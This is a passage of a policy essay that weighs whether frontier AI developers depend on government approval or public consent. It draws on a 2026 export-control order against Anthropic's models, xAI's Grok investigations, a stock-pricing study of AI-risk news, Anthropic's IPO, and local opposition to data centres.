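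Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, the company disabled both models for every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available.

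Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied. It called the reported problem minor and argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), citing Politico, notes that officials had earlier asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that it had resisted. Anthropic kept selling the model after that request but stopped within hours of the legal order, even though the government wanted roughly the same thing both times. This is some of the best evidence that permission matters far more than approval.

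The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company described to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but kept the restrictions on Fable. On June 30, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

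According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had strengthened Fable's safeguards, although they now blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards for testing before a broad release. It would report serious weaknesses quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of this built on testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

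California had asked for much less in SB 53, which doesn't let the state test a model before release. The Commerce Department obtained a promise of such testing by withholding permission for less than three weeks, though a promise that a company makes to recover its best product may not last as long as a law. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law, and it complained that the June order didn't meet that standard.

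Anthropic sued in March, when it had lost official approval, and negotiated in June, when it had lost permission, but that difference alone may not explain its responses. It had much more room to refuse in March, when it could keep selling to nearly all its customers while the courts considered the case. The government was also asking for different things. In February it wanted Anthropic to abandon two limits that the company considered a matter of principle, whereas in June it wanted better security, which Anthropic was already working on.

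### Whether the order slowed development

Anthropic most likely continued developing models almost normally. The order didn't forbid it to train new ones, and the company didn't mention a pause in training in either of its statements about the order. It also kept doing some technical work on the existing models while they were offline, because it had to build the new safeguards.

The main reason to doubt this is that foreign employees who lost access to the strongest models may have worked more slowly, although they could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If, to use invented numbers, a third of the researchers were foreign nationals and each did a tenth less work for 18 days, the company would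 have lost 18 × 1/3 × 1/10, or 0.6 days of research. A longer order would have caused a larger loss, especially if it had also covered models that Anthropic was still developing.

Some of the harm could have appeared later. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, expected other developers to hesitate before releasing their next models and foreign customers to look for suppliers in their own countries, Roytburg reports. Both made these predictions in the first few days. Linthicum also guessed that the dispute would end within 48 hours, but it lasted two and a half weeks.

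Anthropic's revenue grew by 147 percent in the second quarter and 45 percent in the third. The shutdown came in the last weeks of the second quarter, so Anthropic's direct loss of sales fell in the quarter with faster growth. Some customers may have held back afterwards because they had learned that Washington could switch off a product they relied on. But Williams suggests that demand for Claude Code and other products might be nearing saturation, and few companies of this size can more than double their sales every three months. The figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the slower growth.

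A year-long suspension would have been a much harsher test, because Anthropic needs to sell new models to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Even the short suspension led forecasters at FutureSearch to lower their probability of the company listing on the stock market before late May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. They expected the order to add to the risks the company had to disclose, but not to reduce demand much.

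### Whether lost favor led to the order

Several people suspected that the June order was another punishment for the dispute over the Pentagon contract. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, told his followers that he couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic in particular or had become extremely hawkish about national security. Hegseth made it easier to believe that Anthropic was the target when he wrote that weekend that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to remove the company.

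If the suspicion is correct, respect matters much more than the permission view allows, because a company that offends the government in March may lose its right to sell a product in June. One reason to doubt it is that officials also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported. Still, the government only asked OpenAI, while it ordered Anthropic and gave it no time to prepare. That difference might reflect Anthropic's poor standing, or only that Fable was already on sale and had a reported weakness.

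Some of Anthropic's critics thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. It had said that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn reports that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, joked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Cotton-Barratt had this kind of alarm in mind, and the people who controlled the export rules seem to have felt it in June. If the disclosures that safety laws require had the same effect, developers would lose permission by making them.

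### xAI and the Grok investigations

Elon Musk's xAI lost favor with other governments for a reason closer to the legitimization charge. At the end of 2025, people on X, the social network xAI owned, began using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, California's attorney general opened one of xAI on January 14, and the European Commission opened one of X on January 26.

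xAI raised a great deal of money in the same month. On January 6 it announced that it had completed a funding round of $20 billion, well above its target of $15 billion. On January 16 Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of shares on the terms of that round. On February 2 SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI, in a deal that valued the AI company at $250 billion.

xAI's fundraising is only weak evidence that investors ignored the scandal. The company announced its $20 billion round six days before Ofcom opened its investigation, and investors in a round of that size usually negotiate for weeks or months. Most of them had probably decided to invest before the images became a scandal, although they didn't pull out when it began. The Tesla and SpaceX deals came after regulators had acted, but Musk runs both companies and was unlikely to judge xAI by Ofcom's view of it. The case shows that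 a developer with a very rich and loyal backer can get through a regulatory scandal, but it is little guide to how independent investors would treat a developer without such a backer.

xAI also kept some official support. On January 12, the day that Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth said that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its own networks. A few weeks later he would label Anthropic a risk for insisting on limits that he thought were too strict. The two companies were therefore in nearly opposite positions, since xAI had offended regulators who thought that it had too few safeguards, and Anthropic had offended a department that thought it had too many. Both went on building models.

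However, the regulators were investigating what people could do with an image tool, and this did not threaten xAI's ability to train stronger models. In mid-January X restricted the editing of pictures of real people, but a developer can give up a feature like that without falling behind in the race. Potential business partners don't seem to have held the scandal against Musk's company for long. By October, according to Williams, Anthropic had promised to buy computing power from firms including SpaceXAI.

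## Whether investors and staff look for regulatory approval

Most of the investors who backed xAI during the Grok scandal had decided to invest before it began or had ties to Musk. The stock market is a broader test because investors there can choose among thousands of companies. If they care about official approval, a company that loses it should have to offer them a higher return.

Disreputable industries seem to pay more for capital. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, cites a 2009 paper by the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk on alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions that have to respect social norms held fewer of these "sin stocks", and the shares had higher expected returns. Higher expected returns make it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, so this fits the weak form of dependence. Disrepute may not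 explain all of the difference, since these companies also face a greater risk of lawsuits.

### How Shen measured AI risk

Shen looked for a comparable effect from news about AI. Finance researchers call a risk *priced* when investors demand a higher average return for holding the shares it affects. Investors usually don't demand a higher return for trouble at a single company, because they can protect themselves by holding shares in many. A risk is likely to be priced only if it affects many companies at once.

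Shen built the measures in four steps:

1. Out of 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, Shen kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word for risk or uncertainty. Such articles rose from 0.31 percent of the paper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025.
2. A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, sorted the articles' contents into 18 topics. Shen reviewed 20 leading articles from each, with an OpenAI model as a second reader, and dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk.
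3. A program compared the wording of the other 14 topics with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that divides AI risks into seven domains. Only four domains matched: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious actors, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.
4. Shen gave each of the four a daily score, or *factor*, based on how much the paper had written about it. Shen then subtracted the score that earlier days would have predicted, leaving only the surprise.

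None of the topics matched the AI safety and system failures domain, the closest of the seven to the subject of SB 53. So Shen's results can't directly show how investors respond to news about the catastrophes the law addresses.

Shen then estimated each stock's *beta*, meaning how strongly its price had moved with a factor's surprises over the previous three months. Every month, Shen ranked the stocks by beta, split them into five groups, and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the top group and betting against the bottom one.

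The *alpha* of such a portfolio is its return minus the return predicted from familiar influences, such as movements in the whole market or company size. If the portfolio gains 0.9 percent in a month when those influences predict 0.4 percent, its alpha is 0.5 percent.

### The one factor with a price

Of the four factors, only misinformation had a portfolio that earned an alpha Shen could distinguish from chance. That alpha was 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month, depending on which of five standard models Shen used to predict the portfolio's return.

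In a second test, Shen compared the returns of roughly 3,700 stocks with their betas month by month. The misinformation factor had a positive and statistically significant price in all 30 versions of the test, while the other three factors had no such price in any version. The result also held for the years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the later increase in AI news didn't cause it.

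Several things weaken this evidence. Before Shen adjusted for the familiar influences, the portfolio returned 0.43 percent a month, which could easily be luck. Across all versions of the portfolio, only 24 of the 75 alphas were significant, 14 of them at the looser 10 percent standard. The 30 versions of the second test reuse the same news and share prices, so they are much less convincing than 30 separate experiments. Betas also predicted later betas poorly. The gap in beta between the top and bottom groups shrank to about a twentieth of its size in the following month, although the five groups stayed in the same order.

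### Clarity or approval

The "misinformation" factor is misleadingly named, since it rises when the *Journal* writes more about the politics of AI. It comes from a single topic, whose articles deal with elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. It got its name because the program assigned 36 percent of that topic to misinformation, against 34 percent to socioeconomic and environmental harm and 30 percent to malicious use. The factor peaked with news such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders, state laws, and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments.

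Shen interprets these peaks as moments when AI policy became clearer. On this reading, some companies do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they become less clear, and investors want a higher return for bearing that risk. Shen found that companies with high betas also tended to have faster-growing assets. This fits earlier research showing that companies invest less when policy is uncertain, since an expanding company has more to gain from knowing the rules.

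Shen didn't test clarity and approval against each other as explanations, and the events behind the peaks fit both. Companies' public, voluntary safety commitments, for example, gave investors a better idea of the coming rules and also made the companies look responsible.

The choice of companies favors regulatory clarity over legitimacy as the explanation. Of the best-known frontier developers, only Google and Meta were listed on the American stock market in those years. Most of the other companies in the sample used AI or had little to do with it. A supermarket chain gains no respectability from a safety law for model developers, but it may well want to know which rules will apply to its own software.

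Even the clarity reading is uncertain, because the factor measures the amount of newspaper coverage, whether or not the news settled anything. Five articles about a governor vetoing an AI bill would raise it about as much as five about a governor signing one. If the surprises tracked clarity, you might also expect them to fall when a general index of economic policy uncertainty rose. Shen found almost no correlation with that index, though AI may be too small a part of economic policy to show up in it.

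If Shen is right, a modest law could speed up the race by making the rules predictable enough to reassure investors, even if it didn't make anyone respect the developers. A single federal standard would probably do this better than SB 53, because other states can add to SB 53 and Congress can override it. Critics of modest laws could reasonably worry about a faster race, but that is no reason to prefer having no law, since a strict law can be just as predictable as a lax one.

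An event study would be a more direct test. Researchers using this method compare a share's return on the day investors learned of a law with its estimated return on an ordinary day, and treat the difference as the law's effect. SB 53 would be hard to study this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law made Google 0.1 percent more valuable and that investors already thought Newsom was 80 percent likely to sign it. His signature would then raise the share price by only 0.02 percent, too little to distinguish from a normal day's trading. Even a larger rise would not show whether investors liked the company's new respectability, the clearer rules or the absence of a stricter bill. Researchers will have better data for studying future laws because two more frontier developers went public in 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI) in June and Anthropic in November.

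### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, and 93 of its 335 pages were about risks, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Several warnings concern its standing with the government. The company wrote that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It warned that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it that they don't apply to its rivals, or treat it worse when awarding contracts and deciding on visas for its staff. It told investors that it still expected to support political groups and speak out on AI policy.

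Anthropic also listed its open disputes and exposures, including the court case over the Pentagon's label, the chance that the Commerce Department would bring back export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reports.

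In these warnings, Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety might get it into trouble with the people in power, which is almost the opposite of the legitimization charge. But the warnings are about a company that campaigns for rules, and a company is less likely to provoke anyone by quietly obeying a rule that also binds every large competitor.

Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could affect it, so its standing also depends partly on its competitors. Obeying SB 53 protects a developer from the effects of another developer's accident only if the public can tell the two apart.

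In August, CNBC reported that Anthropic's prospectus would also present public resistance to AI and data centers as a key risk, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. SpaceX's earlier prospectus, which devoted 38 of its more than 250 pages to risks, warned that Grok's ability to make non-consensual or exploitative images might cause "reputational damage" and put off users or advertisers, but Gizmodo found nothing in it about opposition to AI itself.

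### Why lawyers warn about so much

Anthropic's long list of risk factors is poor evidence of what worries investors. Companies must disclose risks before selling shares, and the list also protects them legally, as Yang explains in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*. Shareholders can sue if a company omits a risk that later lowers its share price, while including a risk that never matters only makes the document longer. SpaceX, for instance, warned that bad economic and geopolitical conditions could hurt its business, which is true of almost any company.

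Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that warnings about changes in government policy are also routine.

Anthropic's risk section was still unusually long, at 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares technology companies' filings. Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, came second with 50,400 words, and Meta's section had 15,600. Hardly anyone campaigns against quantum computers, so a long risk section doesn't mean that the public or the government dislikes a company. Anthropic also had reason to be thorough because it had talked for years about the dangers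 of its own products. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes the company's warning that such statements "may be used against us in litigation".

Investors' questions before the offering are more revealing. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, met with bankers and investors in San Francisco. According to CNBC's sources, whom Yang cites, they kept asking him about competition, pressure on profit margins from open-source models, and a possible slowdown in data center construction. The last question is partly about whether the public and local officials will let the company's suppliers build. None of the questions is about whether regulators think well of Anthropic, though the anonymous sources may have passed on only the most common ones.

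Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, likewise discussed opposition to data centers and the danger of models going rogue when Lauricella interviewed him for *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Either could stop Anthropic from supplying its product.

### How the shares sold

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, raising about $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that this was the largest share offering ever, ahead of the roughly $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Strong demand let the company enlarge the offering, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price.

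Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the closing price, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Investors who paid $83 a share therefore valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May. In the six months between, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic switch off its two best models for more than two weeks, and an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's label.

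Anthropic raised more money in a day than any company before it while in open conflict with its own government. This is strong evidence that investors don't need official approval before funding a frontier developer, but weaker evidence that approval doesn't affect the price they pay. If the conflict had made investors pay 5 percent less, Anthropic's valuation would have been about $79 billion lower, and the difference would have been hard to detect because its revenue was growing so fast.

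SpaceX is a useful comparison because regulators had investigated its AI business over the Grok images months before its offering. Its prospectus had far fewer pages of warnings, and investors valued it at $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so we can't tell from the difference in value how investors weighed the two companies' troubles with regulators.

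Some investors may even see responsibility as a drawback. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the public's. Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the shares for this reason. Such investors would pay less for a developer that took its safety duties seriously, unless those duties also protected the business.

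### What cheaper money would buy

Frontier developers and their suppliers need a great deal of capital, so even a small change in its cost might matter. Yang puts the technology giants' capital spending in 2026 at several hundred billion dollars, much of it for data centers and their chips. By August 11, Anthropic had committed about $60 billion to computing power in three months, including a $9.1 billion contract with Riot, a bitcoin mining company.

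By August 19, banks had also offered Anthropic about $10 billion of credit as they competed for work on its share offering. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's label in court at the time. Well-known law firms took AI companies as clients too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Wilson Sonsini as Anthropic's firm and Cooley and Wachtell as OpenAI's. Miller had predicted that banks and law firms would avoid a stigmatized AI industry for fear of guilt by association. He could fairly reply that he was predicting what they would do if the public were much angrier than it is today.

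Suppose, as an illustration, that a safety law makes investors slightly more comfortable and cuts the cost of $100 billion of a developer's capital by 0.1 percentage points. The developer saves

**$100 billion × 0.001 = $100 million a year**

Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it spread that evenly over ten years, it would pay $80 billion a year, and the $100 million annual saving would buy about 11 hours of computing. For the saving to cover a week of computing each year, the law would have to cut the cost of the $100 billion by about 1.5 percentage points. Anthropic would have raised $13.9 billion more, 139 times the annual saving, if it had sold its shares at the first day's closing price.

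Shen's results suggest that 0.1 points might be too low, since an alpha of about 0.5 percent a month is 6 percent a year, or sixty times as much. If the full premium applied to a frontier developer and a law removed a tenth of it, the developer would save $600 million a year on its $100 billion, which would pay for nearly three days of computing. But 6 percent is the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of the market, and few laws would move a company even part of the way from one to the other. On Shen's reading, any saving would also come from clearer rules, so it wouldn't show that investors had come to respect the company.

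### Whether staff care about a developer's standing

Employees might be harder to satisfy than investors, because a researcher spends every working day at one company and has to explain that choice to friends, while a fund can own a thousand companies and give most of them little thought. According to Ortutay, Anthropic told investors that it might not be able to keep key staff. Nearly every technology company gives that warning, however.

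Some employees worry about what they're building. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor. A colleague then put the chance of AI causing human extinction at more than 10 percent. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people at the company shared the concern about catastrophic risks, and Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, Nolan notes.

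The researcher left a company that had been complying with SB 53 for more than eight months. Compliance evidently wasn't enough to reassure this person, who objected to the danger of the work itself. Carlsmith had accepted a job at the same company before SB 53 took effect, despite similar fears, so he can't have needed the law's reassurance. These are only two people, and both had thought about AI risk much more than a typical software engineer has. An engineer who knows less about the subject might be more easily reassured to hear that the state monitors the company.

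Employees seem to have had more effect on their companies' political behavior, as when Brockman gave up his second donation to Leading the Future. The people who signed the July statement on pacing wanted the government to do more, so a law they considered too weak might annoy them more than it reassured them.

A modest law could still help developers keep worried employees in another way. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so a researcher who would otherwise have quit might stay, believing they could now raise the alarm from inside. The company would keep a skilled employee who helps it race but who might also report it.

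The government can affect recruitment more directly through immigration. The visa decisions that Anthropic warned about could keep an engineer out of the country even if they admire the company. The June export order had already barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its best models. In both cases the company would need the government's permission, and a good record under SB 53 wouldn't necessarily help it get that.

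Resignation figures will be hard to interpret for a while, because employees who own shares in a private company often have a financial reason to stay until they can sell. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its staff may find it easier to leave on principle. The best test would be to compare how many job offers each developer's candidates accept, and at what pay, before and after the company gains or loses official approval. The effect of a law like SB 53 would still be hard to detect, because it covers all the large developers and could influence only people deciding whether to work on frontier AI at all.

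## Whether data centres depend on public consent

A developer can usually replace an investor, but land with a large supply of electricity is scarcer, and a county council, a utility or a state government can each refuse a data centre there. Residents also have less reason than investors to support one, since they live with the noise and may pay for new power lines while most of the profit goes elsewhere.

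Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warned in Davos on January 20, 2026, that AI companies would "quickly lose even the social permission" to turn scarce energy into tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. He was speaking with Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock (Angelo, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet*). According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers*, he thought companies could keep that permission only if AI improved health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses large and small.

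All of Nadella's conditions are about usefulness, or what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy, and a safety law adds little to that. So the charge holds only if a safety law helps produce the public consent that data centres depend on.

### How opposition grew

In a March 2026 Gallup telephone poll of 1,000 adults, seven in ten opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opposition to a nearby nuclear power plant has never exceeded 63 percent in Gallup's polls (The Washington Times, 2026).

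Other surveys find different levels of opposition, partly because they ask the question differently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that only 49 percent opposed a local data center at about the time of Gallup's poll. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose one, whereas nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. The trend within a single survey is therefore more useful than the level. When Annenberg asked 1,320 adult citizens again in June and July, opposition had risen to 61 percent.

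The Pew Research Center found a similar change when it surveyed 10,548 adults in July and August (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*). Between January and August, the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent, for home energy costs from 38 to 50 percent, and for the quality of life nearby from 30 to 49 percent. In a mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, 75 percent opposed a data center near them and only 4 percent strongly supported one, down from 13 percent a year earlier, TechRadar reported.

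### Blocked projects, pauses and ballots

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks how often opponents of data centres succeed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. Opposition blocked or delayed another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. Those 45 were more than half of the large projects the group had begun tracking in that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

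These totals probably overstate the damage. A project that opens six months late counts the same as one that never opens, and a project that was in trouble in both quarters might be counted twice. Data Center Watch also sells reports on the risk it measures. The opposition movement may also be leveling off. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), but by September Data Center Watch listed only 843.

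State governments then joined in. Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 megawatts in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers wouldn't exempt a project in Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). On July 14 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Hochul's order paused environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write common standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The order halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Any site for training frontier models would easily exceed the 50-megawatt threshold.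 The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, for example, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, 24 times the threshold.

During the summer, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of projects. Some local governments acted before anyone had asked to build, including Independence County, Arkansas, which banned data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

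*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that voters decided 41 local data center measures in ten states on November 3, by CNBC's count, and that only one town voted in favor of the centers. In Ohio, ten cities and villages amended their charters to restrict large data centers, and several measures in the state passed with at least 70 percent of the vote. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had both called for pauses on data center construction. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race.

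The local results are also less representative than they look. A town usually holds such a vote because opponents there have organized. Some votes are only advisory, and Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracked these along with bans and limits on megawatts. Still, the polls suggest that data centers would lose in most other towns too.

### How much computing power opponents have stopped

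How much blocked projects matter to the race depends on how much companies are still building. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the energy research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers that developers planned to finish in 2026, with a total demand of 16 gigawatts. Most of these must already have been under construction when Sightline published its report in February, so 16 gigawatts is roughly the capacity on its way, excluding sites due to open later.

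Data Center Watch measures projects in dollars and Sightline measures them in gigawatts, so comparing their figures requires a guess about the cost per gigawatt. Opponents blocked or delayed $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion including chips, those projects total about 4 gigawatts, a quarter of what companies planned to open that year. If the announced values cover only land, buildings and power, at perhaps $12 billion a gigawatt, the projects total about 16 gigawatts, as much as companies planned to open all year. Even the low estimate is substantial, although some of those projects will still go ahead and others might have failed without opposition.

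Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's projects to be late, which would be 4.8 to 8 gigawatts if the late projects were of average size. It blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition. If opposition accounted for a third of the late capacity, which is another invented number, it would have delayed 1.6 to 2.7 gigawatts, or 10 to 17 percent of the year's planned capacity.

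The largest companies may have lost less than that. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (February 2026), Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology argued that local opposition was a minor concern for big operators, who prefer to expand the campuses they already have. They thought that connecting to the power grid was the main bottleneck and that smaller companies looking for new sites would suffer most. Opposition probably remains a minor concern for campuses that already have power. But Clark and Halsey wrote before New York's moratorium, and they described Texas as having no cancellations about six months before its governor paused grid connections. Opposition is also hard to separate from the grid bottleneck, because power lines, substations and gas plants need approval too, and residents can object to them.

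Opponents of data centers have most likely done little to slow the training of AI models in 2026, because companies trained them in data centers that already existed. A site that a county refuses today would have taken years to open, so the effect will come later, and it could grow if more states follow New York. Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that investment has kept rising.

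A shortage of sites would slow developers as a group without making them less eager to beat each other. It would also give those that already own or rent large campuses an advantage over newcomers. Even so, data centres are the clearest case so far of public disapproval depriving the industry of something it needs. Dislike of them has led directly to refused permits, whereas in the earlier examples customers and investors mostly stayed with a developer that had lost official favour.

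### What opponents object to

People who oppose data centres mostly give practical reasons. Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the effect on local resources such as water and electricity, 22 percent mentioned quality of life, 20 percent the cost of living and 16 percent pollution. Only 14 percent mentioned a negative view of AI. Fortune reported that one resident had complained to local media that when a utility improves its infrastructure, its customers pay instead of the developer.

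These answers may not be the whole explanation. University of Virginia researchers ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged the other facilities on their own advantages and drawbacks, but judged data centers as representatives of the AI industry as a whole. Axios drew a similar conclusion from a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the public affairs firm Milltown Partners, saying that data centers had become a symbol of wider anxiety about AI.

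Annenberg's results suggest otherwise. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, while people's expectations of AI and their demand for regulation hardly changed. Frequent users of AI were much less worried about its effect on the country than people who never used it, yet 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. If residents were mainly passing judgment on AI, you'd expect a larger gap. Clark and Halsey did find a larger gap in their December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters, with regular users noticeably more supportive. Perhaps many of those users have changed their minds since, as electricity bills became a bigger issue.

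Both explanations could be partly right. A resident who distrusts AI companies has less patience with the noise and the bills, and probably doesn't believe a company that promises to keep them down. But people come to planning meetings because of the noise and the bills. A frontier safety law does nothing about either, so it could help only with the distrust.

### Whether a safety law would win over a county

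The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls about AI, came close to testing this in an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Fifty-seven percent wanted to keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, and 21 percent would allow it. When the same data center came with safety guardrails, opposition fell to 38 percent and support rose to 47 percent, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*.

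This poll is the best evidence for the charge in any dispute over data centres, because it suggests that safety rules can make people more willing to accept the data centres the race needs. But comparing a data centre that has safeguards with one that has none makes almost any safeguards sound attractive, and respondents didn't have to weigh them against a higher electricity bill. The safeguards were also tied to the facility, so voters could get them by accepting it. SB 53, however, applies to a large developer whether or not a particular county accepts its data centre. A county that refuses loses none of the law's protections, so the law gives it little reason to accept.

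If a general safety law had a tenth of the effect in the poll, it would reduce support for a ban by about 2 points. In an Ohio town where 70 percent voted for a ban, 68 percent would still have done so. Even the full 19-point effect would have left 51 percent in favour. A small shift could matter more on a closely divided council, where one member might change sides.

New York's politicians offer a rough test of whether safety laws make officials more comfortable with the industry's expansion. Hochul signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in December 2025 and the moratorium on data centers seven months later. The state's legislators had also approved the RAISE Act and their own moratorium bill, which passed by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. If safety laws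 had this effect, New York's officials should have been among the most comfortable in the country. However, the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027, so they hadn't yet seen a developer comply with it.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have reassured voters in California either. Clark and Halsey found that about two months after Newsom signed the law, opposition there was much the same as in New York, Texas and Florida. Most people had probably never heard of the law, which is a reason to doubt that it changed their minds. Opposition then rose across the country in the first months that developers had to comply.

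There is no clear example of an official or company citing SB 53, or a similar law, in a dispute over a data centre site. Hochul's order rested on concerns about energy, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. Data Center Watch's September briefing describes new rules on land use, water, electricity and noise, but does not cover frontier safety laws. Nobody seems to have searched planning hearing records for such an argument, so some cases may have gone unreported. But companies that want to win over residents usually make other promises. Google, for instance, has promised to replenish more water than it uses at its sites by 2030, Gizmodo reported.

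Local acceptance of data centres may well affect the pace of the AI race, more than regulators' opinions affect investors. But SB 53 adds almost nothing to local acceptance, so its effect in the formula for the charge is still close to zero.

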